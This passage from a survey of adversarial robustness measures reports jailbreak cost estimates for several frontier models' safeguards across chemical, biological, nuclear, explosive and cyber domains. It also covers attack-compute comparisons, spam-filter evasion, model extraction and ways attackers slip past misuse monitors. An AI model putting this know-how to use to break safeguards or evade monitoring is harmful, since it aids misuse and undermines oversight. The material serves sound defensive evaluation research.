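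The forbidden requests covered five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Running every attack on every request would have required too many resources, so the researchers tested the attacks in three stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept it if it worked on at least four. They then tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests and kept those that worked on at least half. Finally, they tried the attacks that were left on all 72 requests and counted an attack as universal in a domain if it worked on at least 75% of them.

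In tests in June and July 2026, the random combinations included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The average spending per jailbreak found was about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

A real attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost for an attacker who takes the candidates one at a time, screens each on eight requests and runs a longer test only on those that pass. The longer test has 103 requests, enough to distinguish an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time with reasonable confidence. The expected cost is

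cost = q × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (n / W) × r

where q is the average price of a query, s is the share of candidates that pass the screen and n is the number of candidates. W is the sum, over all candidates, of the probability that each passes both tests. The last factor, r, is at least 1 and grows when the successful candidates are near-duplicates.

This is the formula c / p again, with a candidate attack as the unit. The first two factors give the cost of testing one candidate, and W / n is the chance that a candidate succeeds. The factor r corrects for candidates that are not independent, since ten versions of one trick are harder to find than ten different tricks. Suppose a query costs 5 cents, a tenth of candidates pass the screen, one in fifty passes both tests and none are near-duplicates. Testing a candidate takes 17.5 queries on average, so the expected cost is about $44. An attacker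 who ran the long test on every candidate without screening would pay about $258.

The estimates for the attacker who screens are as follows.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
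| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

Timm and colleagues call a safeguard weak if the cost is below $500, moderate from $500 to $5,000, and strong above $5,000. By this standard, Grok's and Gemini's safeguards are strong for biology and weak for almost everything else, though Gemini's cyber safeguards are just inside the moderate range.

The $14,200 figure comes from the rule of three. Where no candidate succeeded, W would be close to zero and the formula would give an almost infinite cost, so the researchers set W to about 3. This is the highest cost the test can establish, though an attack might cost more. The figure is the same for Claude Fable 5 in every domain and for Grok 4.5 in biology, so it can't show which model is harder to break in biology.

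Timm and colleagues interpret the figure to mean, with 95% confidence, that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200. But the rule of three supports only a claim about the average cost. If that average were exactly $14,200, an attacker with $1,420 would have nearly a 10% chance of success.

The bands also depend on what is assumed about the attacker. If the attacker skips the screen, the cost of breaking Gemini's cyber safeguards rises from $581 to $6,200, which moves them from moderate to strong even though the model is unchanged. The ranking is more stable than the amounts, since Grok remained the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini, under every setting the researchers tried.

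Skill made a large difference here as well. Of the red-teamer's 500 combinations, 385 (77%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. For Gemini, the shares were 46% and 2%. The red-teamer still found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Across the ten pairings of domain and weaker model, the success rates of the red-teamer's attacks and the random ones had a rank correlation of 0.93. Random search therefore seems a fair way to compare safeguards, even though it greatly overstates how many attempts an expert would need.

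These amounts cover only the charges for using the models, not the red-teamer's wages or the cost of building the collection of attacks. The researchers say their estimates assume an attacker who already has their tools. For anyone else, the table shows only relative difficulty. The automatic grader missed about 24% of the successful answers in a sample that people checked, so the estimates are probably somewhat too high.

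More importantly, the test excludes attacks that adapt to the target's responses. Timm and colleagues left them out because they are expensive to run at scale, but acknowledge that they can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The $14,200 bound therefore doesn't apply to the attacks that a determined opponent of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would be most likely to use.

### Comparing defended and undefended models

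The absolute cost of an attack depends on prices, tools and the attacker's skill. Running the same attack with and without a defence and reporting the ratio of the costs can reduce that dependence. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) did this for a defence of the same name, which trains a small language model to assess, before it answers, where a conversation is heading and whether the user's purpose seems innocent. The attacks spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages.

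For each attack they calculate

cost per successful jailbreak = average effort per request / share of requests that succeed

and divide the result for the defended model by the result for the undefended one. Across seven attacks, TRACE reduced the average success rate from 75% to 14.5%. It multiplied the cost per success by between 3.1 and 122.

The figure of 122 is sensitive to a single extra success. Against that attack, the success rate fell from 86.7% to 1.7%, which accounts for a factor of 51. The rest comes from the extra attempts the attacker made per request. But the test had only 120 requests, so 1.7% means two successes. An earlier training stage of the same defence allowed three, and its ratio was 83, about a third lower.

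Miah and colleagues also measure effort in conversation turns for some attacks, complete attempts for others and rounds of automated search for the rest. The unit cancels within each ratio, so it is fair to conclude that TRACE made a particular attack take 3.1 or 122 times as much effort. But the different units make it impossible to infer which attack takes the least effort against the defended model, which is the one a sensible attacker would choose.

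Effort per success also averages over requests of very different difficulty. Suppose that an attacker may try each of ten requests up to ten times, and that five succeed at the first attempt while the other five never succeed. The average effort is 5.5 attempts and the success rate is 50%, so the effort per success is 11 attempts. No attacker would experience that figure, because each request either succeeds at the first attempt or never does.

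### Computation as a common unit

Ehghaghi and colleagues compare different attacks by counting the arithmetic operations each requires. A language model with N parameters performs about 2NL operations to process a text of L tokens, the short pieces into which models divide text. They add up the operations of the target model, any second model that helps the attacker, and the model that judges whether the attack has worked.

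They then plot the share of forbidden requests that have succeeded so far against the average computation used. An attack that succeeds with little computation produces a curve that rises steeply near the left edge. They read off the computation at which each curve reaches half the requests, which is infinite if the curve never gets that high. Unlike a single average, the whole curve also shows how many requests succeed for an attacker with little computation.

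One study tested three kinds of attack. The simplest puts a request into ready-made templates. The second uses another language model to rewrite the request after each failure. The third uses the target's internal calculations to search for effective text, which requires access to its weights. Against a model with no safety training, all three succeeded on every request within ten steps, so the usual success rate was the same for each. Succeeding on half the requests took about 9 trillion operations with templates, 11 trillion with rewriting and 59 trillion with the internal search.

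The differences grew with model size. Between the smallest and largest versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, the computation needed for the internal search rose 20-fold, from 20 to 400 trillion operations. For templates it rose only 2.8-fold, from 8.2 to 22.8 trillion. An attacker can choose the method that needs less computation, so the larger model's attack delay is closer to 2.8 times the smaller one's than to 20 times. More generally, a classifier's attack delay depends on the successful attack that needs the fewest resources, so a defence that only makes more demanding attacks harder doesn't increase it.

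Extra safety training had a mixed effect on another model, Qwen3-4B. It raised the computation needed for templates from 21 to 24.5 trillion operations and for rewriting from 31 to 45 trillion. But the internal search, which never reached the halfway point within ten steps before this training, reached it afterwards at 189 trillion operations. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training used attacks in natural language, which look nothing like the strings that the internal search produces.

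An attacker without access to the target's weights can run the internal search on a small open model and use the resulting text against the target. Text prepared on a model with 0.5 billion parameters succeeded on 15% of requests to a different model with 8 billion. The success rate rose quickly with more computation on the small model, then levelled off within the range tested. When an attack transfers, the attacker needs only the computation for the search on the small model.

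These amounts of computation are tiny. A full run of the most computationally demanding attack took between 3 and 10 hours on one graphics processor and covered 200 requests, or at most three minutes per request. For models of this size, the computation required is unlikely to stop an attacker. Measuring computation is more useful for comparing attacks than for predicting how much effort they take in practice, because it leaves out the attacker's skill and labour. The researchers also didn't test attacks designed around a particular defence, and they expect such attacks would make the models look weaker.

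### Shared attacks and automated attackers

All of these measurements concern the first successful attack. If an attack takes time D to find and time u to use, and m people share it, each person spends D/m + u on average. If 100 people share a universal jailbreak that took an expert seven hours to find, each spends about four minutes plus the time to apply it. The UK AI Security Institute's 10-minute result shows the same effect, since the expert used an attack that somebody else had already published.

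Defenders can respond by repairing the classifier before the attack spreads. Timm and colleagues report that companies patch widely circulated prompts, so their team adapted public techniques instead of copying them word for word. Patching protects against people who can only copy an attack, but much less against those who understand why it worked. Defenders can't patch a model whose weights are already public. The delay for later attackers therefore depends on how quickly the defender can repair the classifier, and attack delay alone doesn't measure how much of the time a classifier is breached.

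Even so, delaying the first success can be valuable. The UK AI Security Institute expects dangerous capabilities to eventually become cheap and widely available, because the cost of building a model with a given ability keeps falling. Strong safeguards on the leading models postpone that point. The time before then, which some call an adaptation buffer, lets governments and others prepare for misuse that they can't prevent indefinitely.

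Automation is a harder problem for the measure, because it changes the price of labour. A delay of seven expert hours offers some protection while experts are scarce, but much less once a program can do the same work overnight for the price of the queries. The experts who broke Anthropic's two-stage version already used automated tools, and the FAR.AI program found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 at $58 each without a skilled person steering the search. A figure in expert hours can therefore become obsolete even if the classifier does not change.

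Ratios such as TRACE's are less affected by this problem, but only if automation speeds up attacks on defended and undefended models equally. It is safer to repeat the test with the best attacking tools available and to publish the date, the tools and the testers' level of access with the result. Automated attacks that take little effort also help defenders, who can run them before release. Timm and colleagues argue that a weakness a simple automated search can find is also easy to patch, so a company has little excuse for leaving it in place.

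## Difficulty of reverse engineering: how much the classifier's answers give away

An attacker learns a little about the classifier's decision rule from each answer to a probe. Difficulty of reverse engineering is the effort needed to work out the rule from those answers, or to build a copy good enough to use. How much the attacker needs to learn depends on the goal.

A spammer who just wants some message to pass the filter needs to learn almost nothing, since an ordinary email to a friend will pass, but such an email doesn't advertise anything. More often the spammer has a particular sales pitch and wants to get it through with as few changes as possible. A more ambitious spammer wants to copy the filter's whole rule, to predict its answer to any message without sending it. Finding small changes that get one pitch through can be far easier than copying the rule.

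### The cheapest input that passes

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, turned the search for a cheap disguise into a mathematical problem. The attacker has an ideal input, such as the pitch in its most persuasive wording, and pays for every departure from it:

cost(x) = Σ c_i |x_i − b_i|

Here b_i is the value of feature i in the ideal input and c_i is the cost of changing that feature by one unit. Removing the product's name, for example, would have a higher cost than removing most other words. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any input that the classifier accepts.

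The attacker starts with one input that the classifier accepts and one that it rejects, may submit any others, and learns only the class of each. Lowd and Meek call a family of classifiers ACRE learnable (for "adversarial classifier reverse engineering") if some procedure always finds an accepted input of minimal cost with polynomially many queries. The number of queries may grow like n or n², where n is the number of features, but not like 2^n. With 100 features, n² is 10,000 and 2^n is about 10^30. The number of queries may also grow polynomially with the length of the descriptions of the classifier and the two starting inputs. If the procedure only guarantees a cost within a factor k of the minimum, the family is ACRE k-learnable. The name is slightly misleading, because the attacker only has to find one low-cost input and doesn't have to learn the classifier's rule.

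Some classifiers are hard to reverse engineer. Suppose a filter with yes-or-no features accepts exactly two inputs, and the attacker starts with the one that is less useful to them. The filter rejects everything else, so its answers don't help the attacker locate the better one, and they may have to try exponentially many combinations of features. But this filter would also reject nearly all legitimate mail.

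Linear classifiers, which include many spam filters, are much easier to attack. When the features are continuous, the attacker changes the rejected input's features one at a time to match the accepted input, until the classifier's answer flips. The last feature changed must affect the classification. The attacker adjusts that feature until the input lies almost on the boundary, then measures how far each of the other features must move to cross it. The shorter the distance, the larger the feature's weight. The minimum-cost disguise changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Lowd and Meek proved that this method gets within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum cost, for any ε > 0.

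A filter that only checks whether each word is present is harder to analyse, since the spammer can't add a fraction of a word. Even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the answer is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. If every change costs the same, the spammer can still get within twice the minimum cost. The spammer starts from an accepted email and counts each difference from the pitch as a change, then undoes every unnecessary change and looks for pairs of changes that a single new one can replace, stopping when neither step works. If a disguise with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most useful change would do more than the two least useful ones in the current disguise combined, so the spammer would have found a replacement.

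Lowd and Meek tried an optimised version of this method on two linear filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, which they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but the simulated spammer mostly worked from a short list of words. They ran 1,000 attacks for each combination of filter and list.

| Filter | Words available to the spammer | Median words changed | Median cost relative to the minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
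|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 most common | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 most common | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 | 95,000 |

The disguises never changed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of words. However, these figures leave out the attacks in which swapping words in the body of the email never changed the classifier's answer, which were 16.3% of those on naive Bayes and 27.6% of those on maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek expect that a real spammer could usually get around this by also changing the subject line or by starting from a different pair of emails.

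A spammer who sends 600 queries an hour would need about 42 hours to send 25,000 and 18 days to send 261,000. Against naive Bayes, the longer word list reduces the typical disguise from 34 words to 23 but takes 16 more days, and many spammers would settle for the 34-word disguise. Lowd and Meek designed their procedure to be easy to analyse, and say that someone who knows the domain could manage with far fewer queries.

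### Evasion without learning the boundary

The method for continuous features recovers the classifier's weights to find a disguise. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) showed in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* that the attacker can find one without this step, and against a much larger family of classifiers, those that are convex-inducing. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A classifier is convex-inducing if either the inputs it accepts or the inputs it rejects form a convex region. Linear classifiers are convex-inducing, and so is an anomaly detector that accepts everything inside a sphere around normal traffic.

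Suppose the rejected region is convex. Under Lowd and Meek's cost function, the inputs that cost at most C fill a diamond centred on the ideal input. With D features the diamond has 2D corners, each of which changes a single feature up or down. The attacker submits the corners one by one. If the classifier accepts one, the attacker has a disguise that costs C. If it rejects them all, it must also reject everything inside the diamond, so every disguise costs more than C. Either way the attacker has narrowed the range in which the minimum cost can lie, and repeats the step with a new C inside that range. To get within a factor 1 + ε of the minimum, the number of rounds needed is

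L = log₂ [ log₂(upper bound / lower bound) / log₂(1 + ε) ]

rounded up, where the bounds are those known at the start. With 1,000 features, a minimum cost somewhere between 1 and 1,000, and a target of 10% above the minimum, seven rounds are enough. That is at most 14,000 queries, or about a day at 600 an hour. No method can guarantee success with fewer than 1,000.

At the end, the attacker knows one good disguise but little about where the boundary runs in most of the space. Learning the whole boundary of a general convex region can take exponentially many queries. Proving that a classifier is hard to copy therefore does not show that it is hard to evade. However, anyone with an accurate copy can search it for disguises, so evading a classifier is at most as hard as copying it and then searching the copy.

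The *'Security Theater'* experiments are consistent with this, since the simpler attack, which built no model of the classifier, did slightly better than the one that trained a substitute.

A polynomial number of queries can still be very large. When the accepted region is the convex one, as with the spherical anomaly detector, the method of Nelson and colleagues needs on the order of D^5 queries for D features, or about 10^15 for 1,000 features. If the attacker measures straight-line distance from the ideal input instead of the sum of the changes, and the rejected region is convex, the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. For 100 features and a target distance 10% above the minimum, it is at least about 10^37 in the worst case. But an attacker who accepts a distance slightly more than ten times the minimum could still use the corner method.

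The theory also assumes the attacker can submit any combination of feature values. A real spammer has to write an email that produces those values, may not know all the features, and may get unreliable answers. For these reasons, Nelson and colleagues present their algorithms as tools for analysts and doubt that attackers could easily use them without modification.

### Measuring a copy

If evasion doesn't require a copy of the classifier, the main reason to make one is that the attacker can query it without limit and without the defender seeing. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from face recognition, where an attacker tries to reconstruct the faces in the training data. Attacking the model directly takes about 20,600 queries per face, or more than 800,000 for all 40 people in the dataset. Copying the model first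 took 41,216 queries, about as many as two direct attacks, and the attacker could then reconstruct every face offline. Copying therefore takes fewer queries overall if the attacker wants three or more faces. Likewise, a spammer may not need a copy of the filter to disguise one message, but might if they run a new campaign every week.

Besides counting queries, researchers judge a copy by its fidelity and its task accuracy. If f is the original, g the copy and y the correct label, then

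Fidelity = probability that g(x) = f(x)

Task accuracy = probability that g(x) = y

Suppose a spam filter and a copy of it each classify 95% of emails correctly. Their fidelity, the share of emails on which they agree, is 100% if they make the same mistakes and 90% if they never get the same email wrong. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) connects accuracy and fidelity to different motives. A thief wants an accurate filter and will be happy if the copy corrects some of the original's errors. An attacker planning to evade the original wants fidelity, because the original's errors let spam through.

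Perfect fidelity is hard to reach by training a copy on the original's answers. Training involves randomness, and the 2019 paper found that small variations in how a graphics processor does its calculations are enough to prevent two runs from producing identical models. The paper's more direct method reconstructs a network that computes the same function. The reconstructed network agreed with the original on every test input, but extending the method to larger networks remained an open problem. Recovering the exact weights is a stricter goal, and *SNIFF* (2020), a paper on extracting networks by inducing faults in them, notes that this is impossible for many types of network using ordinary queries alone.

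Fidelity also depends on which inputs the tester uses. Tramèr and colleagues copied a decision tree for email spam with 42,324 queries. The copy agreed with the original on 100% of inputs drawn at random from the whole feature space, but on only 87% of realistic test data. Random inputs probably rarely fall in the small regions where real emails lie. Anyone who reports a copy's fidelity should therefore say which inputs they used to measure it.

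### What a score reveals

The form of the answer has a large effect on the number of queries. Many classifiers calculate a score before choosing a label, and the commercial prediction services that Tramèr and colleagues attacked returned both. For logistic regression with d features, the score is

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

where w·x is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight and β is a constant called the bias. Rearranging gives

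ln [ f(x) / (1 − f(x)) ] = w·x + β

The attacker knows x and f(x), so each answer gives a linear equation in d + 1 unknowns (the d weights and the bias). Answers to d + 1 independent inputs are enough to solve for all the unknowns.

Take a toy filter that looks for only two words, "pills" and "meeting". The attacker sends three messages.

| Message contains | Score | ln [score / (1 − score)] | What the attacker learns |
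|---|---|---|---|
| Neither word | 0.12 | −1.99 | The bias is −1.99 |
| "pills" | 0.50 | 0 | The weight of "pills" is 1.99 |
| "meeting" | 0.05 | −2.94 | The weight of "meeting" is −0.95 |

The attacker can now work out that a message with both words would score 0.28, without sending it.

In the 2016 tests, this method copied two-class logistic regression models with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with the originals on every tested input. At Google's minimum price then, $0.50 per 1,000 queries, each copy would have cost less than ten cents. Tramèr and colleagues also trained models on Amazon's service and copied them by querying them. The most demanding took 1,485 queries, 149 seconds and $0.15. The number of queries depends on the number of features, not the amount of training data, so copying a model can cost much less than training it.

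A classifier that returns only a label gives away much less. Each answer shows only which side of the boundary the input is on, so the attacker has to find the boundary by repeatedly halving an interval. About ten halvings locate a point on the boundary to within a thousandth of the interval. Lowd and Meek's method needed about 2,050 queries on the same logistic regression models, 50 times as many as with scores. Training a copy on inputs chosen near the estimated boundary took fewer queries, but the copy was slightly less exact, as the first row below shows.

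| Model | Average queries with scores | Average queries with labels only | Agreement on test data with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic regression | 41 | 827 | over 99% |
| Multi-class logistic regression | 260 | 26,000 | over 99.9% |
| Small neural network | 5,410 | 108,200 | 99.2% |

Hiding the scores therefore meant that copying took 20 to 100 times as many queries. The queries still cost little. At Google's price, 2,050 cost about $1 and 108,200 cost about $54. Tramèr and colleagues doubt that copying a neural network with 108,200 queries would save money over paying for its predictions. But getting past an intrusion detector may be worth much more to an attacker than the query fees.

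Services can also raise the number of queries an attacker needs by refusing inputs with missing features. The prediction service BigML accepted such inputs, which let an attacker explore a decision tree from the top down. Copying a tree trained on tax data took 29,609 queries with incomplete inputs and 101,057 without them. For the email spam tree, the number rose from 21,808 to 42,324 without them, and agreement on test data fell from 99.7% to the 87% mentioned above. However, refusing incomplete inputs also turns away honest customers who have missing data.

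These query counts come from small models on services that were not looking for attackers. In *When Not to Classify*, Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017) point out that copying a large neural network might take orders of magnitude more queries. They also argue that randomly generated inputs look so unlike real ones that a service could easily recognise them, even if the attacker spread them over many accounts. An attacker who wants to stay hidden needs realistic inputs, which may be hard to obtain. The query count alone can therefore understate how hard it is to copy a classifier whose owner monitors the traffic.

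However, the attacker may not need a copy of the target classifier. Attacks prepared on a substitute sometimes carry over to the target, as they did against the PDF malware detectors and between language models. When they do, keeping the target's rule secret gives less protection.

### Randomised answers

Another defence is to make the answers unreliable. Sethi and colleagues tested this with an ensemble of 50 linear classifiers, each using a random half of the features. Such an ensemble normally returns the majority vote. In the randomised version, an input that 80% of the members classified as legitimate had an 80% chance of acceptance each time it was submitted. The attacker, who used the Anchor Points method, received some wrong answers and based later attacks on them. Across five datasets, the effective attack rate fell by 22.9% on average.

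An attacker who suspects that the classifier's answers are randomised can submit the same probe more than once. Sethi and colleagues simulated an attacker who submitted each probe five times and kept it only if the classifier accepted it every time. An input with an 80% chance of acceptance passes this check 33% of the time, and one with a 50% chance only 3% of the time, so the attacker keeps mostly inputs on which the ensemble's members agree. This raised the effective attack rate by 16.7%, to within 5.1% of the rate for an ordinary ensemble. Randomising the answers had mainly increased the number of probes the attacker needed, by a factor of up to five.

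The attacker's filtering may also leave the defender worse off later. The inputs that survive five tries tend to lie closest to the legitimate training data, so repeated probing helps the attacker make better imitations. Randomisation also harms honest users, because a legitimate email with 80% of the votes, which would always arrive under majority voting, goes to the junk folder one time in five.

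*Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics* (2012) reports a better result for a different kind of randomisation. The defender switched at random between two spam classifiers trained on different features. Under attack, their accuracy was 86.8%, compared with 66.1% for a single classifier that used all the features. The experiment used a small collection of emails and one type of attack, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to other settings.

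The two results don't necessarily conflict. Sethi and colleagues cite a 2014 proof by Vorobeychik and Li that the best policy is either to choose among the classifiers with equal probability, which works best against targeted attacks, or not to randomise at all, which works best against indiscriminate ones. The 2012 attack seems to have altered existing messages, so each one had to get past whichever classifier the defender picked. Anchor Points is indiscriminate and can use any input that passes, so it can avoid the inputs on which the answers vary.

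### Kerckhoffs's principle

A more basic objection to relying on this measure rests on the principle, stated by the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Security engineers still follow this principle because employees leave, files leak, and users can inspect software on their own devices. If the defender should assume that the attacker knows the system, the difficulty of reverse engineering it would seem not to matter.

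A cipher meets Kerckhoffs's requirement by keeping all its secrecy in a key, which the owner can choose at random and replace at any time. A classifier has no real equivalent, because its weights have to fit the data, so the owner can't choose them freely, and every answer reveals a little about them. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes a theoretical result that an attacker can efficiently reverse engineer any classifier a defender can efficiently learn. This is plausible, since each answered probe gives the attacker a labelled training example.

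The usual reply is that secrecy can still delay an attacker. Sethi and colleagues accept the principle, but say that misleading the attacker is meant to increase the time and effort an attack requires. The delay is most useful if the classifier changes before the attacker finishes. A spammer who needs 18 days of probing to find a good disguise will struggle against a filter retrained every week, if retraining changes the filter enough to make its earlier answers useless. Lowd and Meek asked in 2005 whether the knowledge needed to defeat a classifier today would still be useful tomorrow, and Nelson and colleagues left a similar question open in 2010. A filter retrained on similar mail will probably have similar weights, so much of what the spammer learned may still apply. The spammer could also use the shorter word list and finish in 42 hours.

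Information about a classifier stays secret longer when the deployed model doesn't contain it, which is why Sethi and colleagues also experiment with hiding the importance of some features. To measure how much attack delay comes from keeping the model's contents secret, a cautious defender can run the same attack twice, once with full knowledge of the classifier and once with only probes, and compare the effort required. A single leak of the weights would remove that added delay.

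## Detectability: whether the defender can see an attack

Detectability is how reliably and how soon the defender can recognize an ongoing attack from the traces it leaves. For example, a spammer who sends 25,000 probes to learn about a filter leaves 25,000 messages in the mail provider's records. In a 2018 paper, Sethi and colleagues tested whether attacks look different enough from legitimate inputs for the defender to notice.

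### Probes, attack inputs and falling performance

An attack can show up as unusual probing, as individual inputs that look wrong, or as a decline in the classifier's results.

| What the defender looks for | Example | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | One account sends hundreds of slightly different messages | Delay to alarm: how many queries or hours the attacker gets before the defender notices |
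| A successful attack input | A spam message that the filter has accepted | Detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate |
| A fall in performance | Recall drops from 99% to 5% | Number of labels the defender needs to notice the drop |

An attack may be visible in only one of these ways. A spammer who has copied the filter no longer needs to probe it, and spam that closely imitates legitimate mail may pass every automatic check and be noticed only when recipients complain.

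For single inputs, a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, since a detector that flags everything catches every attack. Researchers therefore fix the false alarm rate before measuring detection. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity at every token to detect help with cyberattacks. When set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used another language model to read the text. It slowed the model's output by only 0.6%, so a company could run it on all traffic. But attacks are rare, and at a 5% rate a million harmless sessions could produce up to 50,000 false alarms.

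Miller and colleagues argue that detecting an attack is useful even when the program that recognises it could also give the right classification, because that classification is sometimes of no use to anyone. If an attacker tampers with an honest person's image on its way to the classifier, that person still wants the correct answer. But if the attacker made the image and is the only one who receives the answer, nobody else benefits from getting it right. An alarm lets the defender block the attacker or call in a person. A self-driving car can pull over, and a hospital can take a new scan instead of diagnosing from a doctored one. Separate detection matters less for a spam filter, where recognising a message as an attack and classifying it as spam both keep it out of the inbox.

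Probing gives the defender many chances to notice an attack. If a detector recognises only 5% of a spammer's probes, and each probe is an independent trial, the first alarm comes after 20 probes on average, and the chance of at least one alarm within 100 probes is 99.4%. False alarms accumulate in the same way for honest users. With a false alarm rate of 0.1% per message, someone who sends 100 ordinary emails has nearly a 10% chance of triggering an alarm. A defender who closes accounts at the first alarm therefore needs to know the false alarm rate per user, which can be far higher than the rate per message.

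A fall in performance is the most direct evidence that an attack is working, but the defender needs labels to measure it. In the earlier example of a classifier that checks a million events a day, 95 of the 989,996 events it accepted were malicious after the attackers adapted. A defender who labelled accepted events at random would need about 10,400 labels on average to find one malicious event, and about 31,000 for a 95% chance of finding any. Finding one would hardly show that recall had dropped, because the classifier also missed an occasional attack before the attackers adapted.

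Disagreement among several models can partly replace the labels. Sethi and colleagues describe a 2009 spam filter by Chinavle and others that tracked how often pairs of classifiers agreed and treated a drop in agreement as a sign of change. Smutz and Stavrou later used a sudden rise in disagreement across a whole ensemble to detect attacks on a classifier of PDF files, without outside labels. Sethi and Kantardzic's Predict-Detect system, which also addresses repair, similarly uses disagreement with a hidden second model.

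### Adversarial margin density

Adversarial margin density uses this idea to measure how visible an attack is. Suppose that legitimate email differs from spam in both its wording and its sending address, and that one model uses only the wording and another only the address. The two models will disagree about spam that imitates legitimate wording but comes from a suspicious address, and they will rarely disagree about legitimate email.

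To calculate the measure, Sethi and colleagues train an ensemble E of 50 linear support vector machines on the defender's original data, giving each model a random half of the features. They then take the attack inputs that the deployed classifier wrongly accepts and let the ensemble vote on each one. If p_E(legitimate | x) is the share of models that vote legitimate on input x, the gap between the two sides is

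d(x) = |p_E(legitimate | x) − p_E(malicious | x)|

An input lies in the margin if d(x) is no greater than a threshold θ, which they set to 0.5. The measure is then

Adversarial margin density = (accepted attack inputs with d(x) ≤ θ) / (all accepted attack inputs)

With 50 models, of which k vote legitimate, d(x) = |2k − 50| / 50. A vote of 37 to 13 gives 0.48, which is inside the margin, and 38 to 12 gives 0.52, which is outside. An input therefore lies in the margin when between 13 and 37 models vote legitimate. The adversarial margin density counts only the attacker's inputs that the classifier accepts. If an attacker submits 1,000 inputs, the classifier accepts 900, and 252 of those lie in the margin, the density is 252 / 900 = 0.28.

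A high margin density suggests that the attacker has imitated only some of the features that distinguish legitimate inputs. A value near zero means that most of the models classify accepted attacks as legitimate, whichever features they use. Sethi and colleagues therefore expect attacks with a high margin density to be easier to detect without labels and easier to recover from.

### An attacker who keeps only confident inputs

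The attacker can use the same method. Sethi and colleagues extended the Anchor Points attack, in which the attacker collects accepted probes and later submits blends of them. In the extended version, before blending the probes, the attacker trains a separate ensemble of 50 models on the probes and the classifier's answers, and discards every probe on which fewer than 45 models agree. The attacker never sees the defender's data or the ensemble the defender uses for measurement.

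The defender's classifier in this experiment was itself an ensemble that used random subsets of the features. The last two columns below combine margin density with the effective attack rate to estimate the share of all attack inputs that the classifier accepted and that fell outside the margin.

| Dataset | Margin density, ordinary attack | Margin density, confident attack | Accepted outside the margin, ordinary attack | Accepted outside the margin, confident attack |
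|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.28 | 0.01 | 71% | 99% |
| CAPTCHA (people or bots) | 0.19 | 0.002 | 81% | almost 100% |
| Phishing web pages | 0.62 | 0.19 | 37% | 81% |
| Handwritten 0 and 8 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 25% | 78% |
| Handwritten 1 and 7 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 33% | 84% |

Margin density fell by 0.38 on average, while the effective attack rate rose to 99.9% on every dataset. The share of attack inputs that got past both the classifier and the margin rose from about half before the filtering to nearly 90% afterwards.

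These results show how much an attacker can learn from ordinary probes, but margin density is only a proxy for detection. Nobody ran a detector in this experiment, and the measure includes no false alarm rate. If the ensemble's models also disagree on 20% of honest inputs, a margin density of 0.2 doesn't help the defender spot an attack. If they disagree on almost no honest inputs, even a very low value may be enough. The models probably disagree on very few honest inputs in the synthetic data, because each of the ten features averages 0.75 for legitimate inputs and 0.25 for malicious ones, with a standard deviation of only 0.05. A campaign of 10,000 accepted attacks with a margin density of 0.01 would produce about 100 inputs on which the models disagree, when the defender normally sees none. Sethi and colleagues conclude that this attack would go "totally unnoticed", which seems too strong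 for a large campaign.

Margin density counts only accepted attacks, so it can also be the same for very different classifiers. A classifier that accepts every attack and one that accepts one in a thousand may both have a margin density of 0.3. A report should therefore give the effective attack rate as well.

The result also depends on the ensemble and the threshold θ. Raising θ from 0.5 to 0.8 would widen the margin from 13–37 votes to 5–45, making the same attack look more visible. Nearly identical models would rarely disagree, so their density would be near zero for any attack. Two values are comparable only if they come from the same kind of ensemble, with the same share of features per model and the same threshold.

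### Remembering earlier queries

Margin density treats each input separately. A "stateful" defence, which keeps a record of each user's past queries, can also look for the series of queries used to find an attack. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) developed this approach for image classifiers in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*.

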